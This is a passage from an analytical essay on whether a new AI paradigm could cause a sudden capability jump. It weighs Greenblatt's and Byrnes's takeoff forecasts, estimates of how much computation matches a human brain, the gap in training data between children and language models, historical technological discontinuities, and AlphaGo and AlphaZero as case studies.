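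Another commenter estimated the computation of a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. By that estimate, Greenblatt's inefficient algorithm would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat less than Grok 4's training used. OpenAI kept half of its chips for research in late 2025, and those could supply this much computation in ten days. The overhang would therefore still matter in Greenblatt's scenario, because existing chips could train an AI that matches top experts even with a very inefficient algorithm.

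The remaining 1,000-fold improvement would take over six years at the recent rate of threefold a year, although AI systems that do research could shorten that time. A large company would probably achieve it first, since few others have enough chips. Governments would at least know where the big clusters are.

A less efficient first version would slow progress. If it needed 100,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, the same OpenAI chips would take almost three years to do that much computation. Greenblatt accepts that data centres built for language models would allow fast growth for a time. After that, developers would have to wait for factories to make more chips.

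The two also argued about Go, because Byrnes had compared the next paradigm to AlphaZero. Greenblatt pointed out that Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Byrnes replied that the older programs correspond to language models, and AlphaGo and its successors to the new paradigm. Greenblatt said that in that case, language models would first automate a large share of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute. That is very different from a small team doing it with a few chips. Byrnes had already called the analogy imperfect, and the two did not resolve the point.

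### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt does not rule out a sudden jump. In his comments, he gave rough probabilities for several events:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A small team takes an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks | 3% |
| A jump worth at least two years of AI progress happens before AI can fully automate AI research | 10% |
| A jump of that size happens at any point before extreme superintelligence | 20% |
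| Language models turn out to be the main route to full automation of AI research, if human-level AI arrives before 2035 | 65% |
| Developers reach superintelligence basically by scaling language models | 30% |

The 3% covers only the case where a team with less computing power than 32 H100s succeeds before any larger group builds powerful AI. Greenblatt also assumes that other developers aren't deliberately holding back. The same team taking six months would not count, nor would a big company using 100,000 chips. His estimate for a sudden takeoff of any kind would therefore be much higher. He adds that in a real forecast he would go slightly above 3%, out of respect for people who think the event more likely.

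Greenblatt's estimates for a two-year jump are more relevant to overhangs. About half of the 20% falls after AI can do all AI research by itself. He thinks more chips, more researchers and more automation all make such a jump more likely, and that people in AI safety somewhat underrate it.

He also describes a fast takeoff that needs no sudden discovery. Each tenfold increase in effective compute now raises skill by roughly one standard deviation, but around human level that gain could rise to between four and six. AI would then pass through the human range within months or perhaps weeks. He guesses that a human brain ten times larger would gain about four standard deviations of IQ once adapted to its new size.

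Greenblatt expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years, with some chance that it takes a decade. Byrnes expects zero to two years, so the ranges overlap. The two researchers differ more about what happens beforehand, since Greenblatt, unlike Byrnes, expects large companies to build superintelligence after weaker versions have already done a great deal of work.

### What evolution suggests

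Another commenter supported Greenblatt with an argument about evolution. Natural selection works by local search, in which a small change to an existing animal spreads if it helps the animal reproduce. Twenty parts that do nothing until all are present would almost never evolve this way. If the human brain depends on 20 innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared. The exception would be an algorithm so simple that evolution could find it in about one step, which the commenter considered implausible.

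AI developers who had found some of the 20 should then have something that partly works. The commenter suggested it might match human ability but use an enormous amount of compute, or perform like an unskilled worker. Finding the rest might take a lot more work.

The same commenter noticed a gap in this argument. One of the innovations might provide most of the benefit. Weaker versions would still come before it, but they would be much weaker.

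The commenter who compared AI to a copied steam engine, which may not run until its last part is in place, also objected that rat brains might already contain every fundamental insight behind human intelligence. To get from a rat to a human, evolution also had to supply a larger brain with oxygen and protect it from cancer, whereas a researcher could "just change one number" and buy more chips. This is especially relevant to an overhang, because the existing chips might be enough to take an AI from rat level to human level. The rat-level AI would be a weaker version in Christiano's sense, but it would hardly impress anyone who already had a language model.

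Byrnes does not think evolution is evidence against his view. He agrees that partial versions may work a little, but he expects them to do nothing that language models can't until almost every part is in place. The first commenter then asked why most of the work should come before that stage, since there could be a lot before it and a lot more afterwards. The commenter argued that the human genome has room for 20 innovations, and that the cortex's six or so layers, with their different types of neurons and connections, suggest at least six. Byrnes's main answer is again that the core of intelligence is simple, so they mainly disagree about how many important ideas it contains.

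The evolution argument is good evidence that parts of the brain's design are useful without the rest. But those parts only had to be useful to an animal competing with similar animals. An early version of a new AI paradigm has to compete with language models that companies have spent years improving, which is a much higher standard.

### A new paradigm that continues the old trend

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that past paradigms allowed further scaling after the previous one had stopped turning compute into results efficiently. He therefore expects a new paradigm to resume progress where language models stall, and at the same rate. If he is right, one could forecast AI by extending the trend in language models, even if something else eventually replaces them.

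Other technologies offer some support for a gradual arrival. In an online discussion of AI paradigms, one participant suggested that a radically new design usually starts out worse than the existing one and is commercialized as soon as engineers make it slightly better. Performance therefore rises fairly smoothly, even though the design has changed completely. Another participant gave the example of cars, which were not developed from horses but were only a little better than them around 1910. Before refrigerators, people shipped ice from Maine, and early refrigerators could contaminate their ice with ammonia. Rockets were an exception, with a real jump in capability.

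The second participant also judged that the change from recurrent networks to transformers had less than doubled the rate of improvement. A single innovation that packed eight years of progress into one would have to raise the rate eightfold. The participant thought it more likely that a new architecture would appear, overtake transformers about two years later, and then speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

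These examples help explain why a new paradigm might start near the level of the old one, though they are less helpful on what happens next. Existing factories could not make a 1910 car several times faster, but if a new AI method matched the best language models after a small training run, its developers could give it thousands of times more compute within days. Performance could therefore jump a week after the new method overtook the old one, even though it was continuous at the point of overtaking.

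How sudden the jump is therefore depends largely on how much compute the new method is using when it catches up. If it already needs one of the world's largest clusters, as Greenblatt expects, little overhang is left and further growth has to wait for new chips. If it needs only a few dozen chips, Alexander's trend could break very quickly.

### Why a better paradigm might be far away

Some of Byrnes's readers see no reason to expect a better paradigm in the next few years. One argued that people expect human-level AI so soon only because language models have succeeded. If language models stall, nothing suggests that researchers will find something much better within five or ten years. Neuroscientists have been searching for a long time and still haven't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one.

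Another reader pointed to newer architectures such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which roughly match the transformer. If such different designs perform about equally well, they may share a limit that no change of architecture will remove, in which case most further gains will have to come from scale. The same reader cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks AI researchers have already discovered many of the secrets of the cortex. Someone replied that the limit might come from the approach these architectures share. They all learn mainly by predicting text, so comparing them provides little evidence about a paradigm that learns in another way.

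A third reader suspected that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that language models lack an equivalent of the brain regions beneath it. If so, human-level AI might be a language model with some additions, and developers would not need a new paradigm.

The main reply to these doubts was that experiments have become cheap. When Byrnes published his post, a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $200,000, and the commenter who gave this figure expected the cost to fall to around $30,000 five years later. Many more groups will be able to test new ideas with as much computation as a brain may use in a lifetime. The commenter thought these reasons alone could justify at most about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years. The chance would be higher if a new paradigm could build on language models.

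Even if the sceptics are right about timing, a late discovery could cause a sudden jump. As long as companies keep adding chips, the overhang will be larger when the discovery comes, and the new method might also have a bigger advantage by then. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, imagines a world where nobody had discovered the transformer. The transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grows with compute, so even a terrible version built in 2026 might be 100 times more efficient than recurrent networks, compared with 1,000 times for a good version. A weaker version would come first, as Christiano and Greenblatt expect, but it would already be a huge improvement. Forethought also thinks that researchers would need less skill to notice the advantage as experiments grew, so they probably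 could not have overlooked the transformer for long.

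## Whether the brain shows that far more efficient algorithms exist

The human brain is the main evidence that a far more efficient learning algorithm exists. People learn to do science and run companies with a brain that uses about 20 watts, and they hear or read less than a billion words before adulthood. But the brain's efficiency advantage over AI is different for energy, arithmetic and data. Arithmetic matters most to the dispute over sudden jumps because it determines how much a new algorithm could learn on existing chips. The brain's low energy use comes largely from the physics of neurons, so a developer who copied its algorithm onto a chip would not get that advantage.

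### How much arithmetic would match a brain

Neurons do not perform FLOP, so nobody can count the brain's operations directly. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) examines how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do every cognitive task a brain can do. Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

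His main method starts from the signals between neurons. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith estimates that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second on average. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition. More complicated models need up to about 100 operations. The result is:

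10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second

Some older estimates were higher because they assumed around 100 spikes per second, which would take more energy than the brain can supply. According to a 2003 study that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would already take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

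Carlsmith compared this range with three other kinds of estimate:

- Engineers can work out what it takes to imitate one part of the brain and scale up. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations per second, which gave him 10^14 for the brain.
- Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. At 20 watts, the brain could pay for at most about 10^22 erasures per second.
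- The research group AI Impacts compared how fast brains and computers pass signals between their parts, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match a brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. Less compute than these figures might also be enough. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying a single bridge, which can show that some number is enough but not that fewer would fail.

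The estimates are also less independent than they look. Most published figures multiply synapses by firing rates, so those figures would all be wrong if spikes are the wrong thing to count. Neuroscientists cannot yet check the method on a simple animal. They have had a map of the connections between a roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

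### Why Byrnes expects a lower figure

Byrnes's claim that one gaming chip would be enough depends on a lower estimate, which he defends in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He prefers the low end of each of Carlsmith's ranges and gets 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second. He then argues that the true requirement is even lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he admits he has no justification for that number.

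His reason is that imitating neurons is a wasteful way to run whatever algorithm they carry out. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them. Similarly, the Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, but a programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly in software struggled to run its games at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC. Less exact programs had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

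Byrnes therefore regards 10^14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip released in 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13. He gave a 75% chance that a PC with this chip could run, at human speed, an AI with the scientific ability of John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the 20th century.

This estimate is for running the AI about three years after people widely know how to build one, so the first version could still need much more compute, as Greenblatt expects. Byrnes doubts that the first version would need one of the largest clusters, because researchers run far more experiments on small clusters, and a startup or university group might find the algorithm first.

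### A lifetime of computation

Growing up takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates of the brain's FLOP per second and compares each total with an extrapolated 5 × 10^27 FLOP for a frontier training run in late 2026.

| FLOP per second to match a brain | FLOP over 10^9 seconds | Time on 100,000 H100s | Frontier run compared with one lifetime |
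|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 10^22 | 4 minutes | 500,000 times as much |
| 10^14 (Byrnes's upper bound) | 10^23 | 40 minutes | 50,000 times as much |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's best guess) | 10^24 | 7 hours | 5,000 times as much |
| 10^17 (high end of Carlsmith's range) | 10^26 | 1 month | 50 times as much |

Algorithms have recently become three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a 5,000-fold gain would take about eight years. A 50-fold gain would take less than four years, and a 500,000-fold gain about twelve.

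The last column measures algorithmic efficiency only if the AI and the person end up equally capable. Frontier models know far more than any one person, so some of the extra computation went into knowledge that no single person has. For anything that people still learn better, the brain's advantage would be larger than the table shows.

If matching a brain takes 10^17 FLOP per second, the high end of the range, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with only a fifth of the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. GPT-4's weaknesses might then have come as much from too little compute as from a poor algorithm.

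Despite this uncertainty, all four rows are consistent with an overhang. If developers had an algorithm that learned as a brain does, their existing hardware could probably do the arithmetic it required.

### What the genome and the cortex suggest

An efficient algorithm might exist but be too complicated for anyone to find. Byrnes cites the genome and the cortex as evidence that the algorithm is fairly simple.

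The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. That is the size of a language model with 375 million parameters of 16 bits each. Storing even one bit for each of 10^14 synapses would take 12,500 gigabytes, about 17,000 times as much. The genome therefore cannot list the brain's connections. It can only hold rules for growing them and changing them with experience, and the same space also has to hold the instructions for the rest of the body.

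The small size of the genome is strong evidence that nearly all of an adult's knowledge comes from learning. It is weaker evidence that the learning rules are easy to discover, since even a few megabytes of unfamiliar code could take researchers decades to work out. A short program can also take an enormous amount of arithmetic to run, so the genome's size provides no evidence about how much compute is needed.

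The cortex argument goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in 1978 that every area of the cortex works in basically the same way. The areas have similar layers and cell types, and differ mainly in where their signals come from and go to. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT later tested this idea on newborn ferrets by rerouting signals from their eyes to the pathway that normally handles sound. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets responded to lights as if they could see them.

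If one method handles sight, sound, language and planning, researchers mainly need to find that method. However, cortical areas differ in their cell densities and layers, and people need other parts of the brain to learn. Transformers are similarly general, since engineers use nearly the same architecture for text, images and sound. The uniform cortex suggests that a single general method is enough for human intelligence, but not that this method is better than the one developers already have.

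### Whether evolution did the training

A common objection to the lifetime sum is that it leaves out evolution and so counts only the last stage of the brain's training. A language model starts with random parameters, while a baby starts with a brain that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, quantified both possibilities in a 2020 forecast of when companies could afford to train transformative AI. Her "lifetime anchor" starts from the 10^24 FLOP that one person's brain performs while growing up. Her "evolution anchor" is about 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. All 50 million H100-equivalents of late 2026, working together, would need more than 100 billion years to do that much computation. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and the lifetime anchor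 5%, and put most of the rest on estimates based on how neural networks scale.

If developers had to repeat evolution's work, existing chips would be useless for it and there would be no overhang. But evolution can only have passed on what fits in the genome's 750 megabytes. That is enough for a good design and some useful instincts, such as those that help a foal stand within about an hour of birth, but too little for a trained network with 10^14 connections. Evolution's work therefore looks more like researchers designing an architecture and tuning its settings than like a training run.

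The 10^41 FLOP is then the compute needed to find the design by blind trial and error. Researchers can reason about what went wrong, so they should need far less, though nobody knows how much less. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned some details of the brain, but thinks a small team could get them right with some experimentation. This is a guess, and if he is wrong, the algorithm would take longer to find but would not need more compute to run.

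Byrnes also noticed that brains and AI systems divide their computation very differently between learning and working. By age 20, an engineer's brain has done about 20 times as much computation as it does in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thought the ratio for AI might be several hundred million.

Carl Shulman's explanation is that people die long before they have learned as much as their brains could hold. A common scaling rule for language models recommends about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. If a brain has 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse, and a person takes in the equivalent of ten tokens a second, the recommended training would last about six million years. On this view, a brain is far larger than the rule recommends for the experience it gets, and the extra size may help it learn more from each experience.

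Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it is the main explanation. People often stop improving at a skill after enough practice, which would be odd if they were millions of years short of experience. He also thinks the cortex learns too differently from a transformer for the same scaling rule to apply.

### Memory, wiring and energy

So far the comparison has used only operations per second, which may be the wrong measure. Carlsmith warns that memory or communication is often the bottleneck. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so his program regenerated them at every step. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced an index that compares chips for running AI by memory and communication as well as FLOP per second.

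Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brains and computer hardware, makes the strongest case that this changes the answer. A graphics chip of 2022 could perform about 10^15 simple operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from memory, so it had to use each byte about 1,000 times to run at full speed. In a brain, the ratio of operations to bytes read is close to one to one, because a synapse both stores information and takes part in the calculation.

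Cannell expects training a human-level AI to take around 1,000 graphics chips, a number set by memory rather than arithmetic. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, since 10^14 synapses at one byte each need 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s.

Byrnes replies that an adult brain stores far less than its number of synapses suggests. He estimates that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold around 10 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 could read 100 times a second.

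Byrnes later raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, about four times the RTX 4090's memory, because of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also conceded that he had confused the information a brain stores with its capacity to store information. A learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many possible ideas, most of which turn out to be wrong. Byrnes stood by his probabilities, but both corrections make training on a single gaming chip look less likely.

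The difference between one chip and 1,000 matters less for the overhang than it seems. If Cannell is right, most small groups could not afford the training run, but it would use only 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. An algorithm that runs badly on graphics chips, however many a company has, would be a more serious problem.

Cannell also argues that the brain is near the physical limits of energy efficiency, if one includes the energy needed to move signals along its wiring. Carlsmith cites an older estimate that neurons and synapses use 100,000 to 100 million times the theoretical minimum energy. Much of the disagreement is about whether moving a signal counts as useful work. Byrnes points out that a nerve fibre spends energy along its whole length without computing anything, while Cannell considers this energy use unavoidable when computing with many connected parts.

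An H100 uses up to 700 watts to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. If a brain does equivalent work on 20 watts, it is about 35 times more energy-efficient. Even if no computer could ever improve on the brain's energy use, a jump could still happen. The electricity to run an H100 for an hour costs about 7 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the companies that own these chips already have the power to run them. Cannell's limit applies to how far hardware could surpass the brain, and does not rule out a new algorithm that needs thousands of times less arithmetic than today's language models.

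### The gap in data

People also learn language from far less text than AI does. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the difference at 10,000 to 100,000 times. Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist who studies how children learn words, posted a formula for a person's total exposure in *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"* (mcfrank, 2024). It uses a range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and the upper estimate adds 250,000 words a week from age five. By age 20, the total is between 24 million and 435 million words.

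Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 11.5 trillion words, roughly 26,000 to 480,000 times as many as a young adult has encountered.

The comparison leaves out much of what children learn from. Frank's possible explanations include knowledge children have before they hear any language, what they see and touch, and their conversations with other people. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 10^14 bytes to the brain, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. But people who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason, with far less sensory data, so vision cannot be the whole explanation.

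*Baby Scale* (2026) tested what language models can learn from the words alone, by training them on transcripts of videos of individual children aged six months to three years. The models' grammar improved reasonably well with more data, but their grasp of meaning and of the world improved less than that of models trained on artificial text. Children may learn many facts about the world from sources that a transcript doesn't record.

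### Experiments on learning from less data

Since 2023 researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge, which limits a model's training text to 10 million or 100 million words. A common test is BLiMP, a set of paired sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model it reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score around 90%. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that Pythia-160m, an ordinary small language model, scored 74% after about 230 billion words. GPT-BERT scored higher with less than a two-thousandth as much text, although it went over that text many times and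 the two evaluations may differ in detail.

So most of the gap in basic grammar has closed, but other gaps remain. Bazin and colleagues note that children process grammar much like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. GPT-2 models trained on up to that much text barely beat chance on tests of forming questions. Much of the improvement on BLiMP came within the first 10 million words, and more text helped little with the constructions that models found hardest.

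Recent progress has also been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers limited models to about ten passes over the text in 2025. Among models trained on 100 million words, the winning entry for language tasks scored 58.4, while the best version of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, scored 63.0. Among models trained on 10 million words, the winner beat the best version of GPT-BERT by one point.

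In September 2026 an autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine took first place on the public 10-million-word leaderboard. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averaged 42.25 across nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from another team. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing scores 37.5, the leading entries scored between 36 and 41.

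The learning curves of children and language models also differ in shape. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary records for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank measured this speed-up with an exponent that equals 1 if every hour of listening counts equally. The exponent was between 10.6 and 13.3 for children and stayed close to 1 for GPT-2 models trained on speech to children.

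An algorithm that learned faster the more it knew could increase its advantage over transformers as training went on. But children's memory and processing speed also improve as their brains mature during these years, and Frank's data don't show whether children learn faster because of this growth or because of a better way of learning. His figures also come from parents' reports, not a controlled experiment.

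Better use of ordinary methods can close part of the data gap. Text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows about fourfold, so Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how to train a model when text is scarce but compute is plentiful. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on the same text for up to four passes was nearly as good as training on new text, but the benefit of further passes quickly declined. Kim and colleagues found that too many passes eventually made models worse, because the models fitted the training text too closely.

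They strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times the usual setting. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With 200 million tokens of text, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each together did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to unlimited compute raised that multiple to 5.17. If the gap with people is 100,000-fold, closing it would take seven gains of that size multiplied together.

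Kim and colleagues got a larger saving when they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and combined averaged 40.6%, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but some of it came from better training settings that weren't used for the 73-billion-token model.

These savings in data require much more compute. Under the rule that Kim and colleagues used for groups of models, each of the five 1.4-billion-parameter models makes 16 passes over the text. Together they use 80 times the compute needed to train one such model on a single pass. Brains may also use extra compute to learn from less data, if Shulman is right that they are oversized for the experience they get. A learner that needs little data may need a lot of compute, so the data gap alone does not show that human-level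 AI could be trained with little compute. It does suggest that a company with plenty of chips could get much more out of the text it already has.

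## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 as tests of sudden progress

Even if a far more efficient algorithm exists, it might not arrive suddenly. The usual test cases are three systems from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaZero taught itself Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in 2017. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Each time, a new method made better use of existing chips. Both sides of the dispute cite these cases, partly because each side measures suddenness differently.

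### Measuring a jump in years

The most thorough study of past jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. The researchers took records such as the longest bridge span, worked out how fast each had been rising, and calculated how many years early each new record came:

size of jump = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the old record

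In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one of more than a hundred years. Many of these trends were too patchy to show what should have come next. When the researchers counted only clear departures from the earlier trend, 12 of the 38 (32%) had a jump of more than a hundred years, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

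Even 32% is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count that found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, as the paper assumes, the rate is 8%.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked for what the ten events had in common. Four of them set records for crossing the Atlantic, including the first telegraph cable and the first non-stop flight. Planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing speed, because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles. The first that could, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. A new AI paradigm could likewise improve unnoticed until it could do a task that people care about, and then be far ahead. But anyone who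 had followed the speed and range of planes could have seen the jump coming.

Some of the other jumps came from unusual spending. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was that large mainly because its designer thought such a ship was a good idea, and it lost money for years. Nuclear weapons combined heavy spending with newly discovered physics and a threshold, the critical mass. They released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, while the best earlier explosives released about twice as much as TNT.

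Jumps were more common in single features, such as size, than in measures of overall performance. They also tended to start periods of faster progress. Growth sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a ten-year jump. Ratings of the best chess programs rose so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* singles out a jump of only four years, in 2008. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered just two years.

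However, ten years of progress is a very high threshold in a field that moves this fast. Even a sudden 10,000-fold gain in efficiency would fall short, because it equals 8.4 years of algorithmic progress at the recent rate. AI Impacts' base rates therefore provide little evidence about jumps of the size that matter in AI.

### AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. From 2006, the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position and spends more time on the moves that do well.

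Silver, Huang and colleagues added two neural networks to this search in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). The policy network, which suggests moves, learned from 28 million positions in games between strong amateurs. It predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. A copy of it then improved by playing against itself. The value network learned from 30 million positions in these self-play games to estimate which side would win.

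During a match, AlphaGo runs many simulations before each move. At every position in a simulation it picks the move with the highest value of:

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much the program explores. The search therefore starts with moves a strong human might play and gradually relies more on its own results. When it reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the outcome of a quick simulated game, and uses the result to update Q for every move that led there. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

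Go and chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, was rated 2,890, and the best earlier program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, the program Zen reached the amateur grade of 3 dan on a popular Go server in 2010. By 2015, Zen and Crazy Stone were at 6 dan. If a grade is worth 160 to 230 points, programs had been gaining roughly 95 to 140 points a year. At that rate, AlphaGo's lead of 961 points was worth about seven to ten years of progress. The lead of the version that ran on many machines, rated 3,140, was worth about nine to thirteen years.

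Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo with parts removed and with different numbers of chips, which helps to separate the method from the spending.

| Program | Processors (CPUs) | Graphics chips (GPUs) | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo without either network | 48 | 0 | 1,457 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo on many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
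| AlphaGo on many machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

With one GPU, AlphaGo was about 250 Elo points ahead of the Go program Crazy Stone. Seven more GPUs added 709 points and brought it close to Fan Hui, the European champion, who had a rating of 2,908. A further 35-fold increase in GPUs added only 278 points. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, concluded that AlphaGo's Elo rating grew at best linearly as its hardware grew exponentially.

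The two causes overlap, because the older programs ran on ordinary processors and the neural networks gave DeepMind a way to use GPUs. This is a small example of an overhang, since the GPUs were already on sale and a new method made it possible to use them for stronger play. Training also took fairly little compute. The three main stages used 50 GPUs for about a month in total.

There were warnings before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. Researchers had published all its main ingredients years earlier. In the months before the announcement, Facebook's program gained two or three grades by using neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted superhuman play in about four years, but Crazy Stone's developer thought it was still a decade away.

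AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the result private for almost four months. It became public in late January 2016, six weeks before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Lee judged AlphaGo by the October games and expected to win easily. By March DeepMind had raised its rating by about 600 points, and Lee lost 4–1. A weaker version did come before the one that beat Lee, but it was out of date by the time people could study it.

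Other developers needed about a year to catch up. Results on computer-go.info show professionals beating Zen and Crazy Stone in even games in April and June 2016. By early 2017 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, was beating top professionals online.

Yudkowsky and Christiano drew opposite conclusions from this history. Yudkowsky argued that small technical steps can produce large jumps in ability, because AlphaGo contained very little new technology and still broke the trend in Go. Christiano saw AlphaGo as an example of what happens when a rich company enters a neglected field. The tests with different hardware partly support both views, since the networks explain much of the jump but earlier Go programmers did not have DeepMind's money or staff. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, raises the question of whether Go programs would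 have improved suddenly at all if there had been money in the field earlier.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo learned first from human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed that stage in 2017. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with a random network and played against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then learns from the search by minimising:

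(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's forecast v with the game's actual result z. The second compares the network's move probabilities p with those from the search, π, and the third keeps the parameters θ small. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee.

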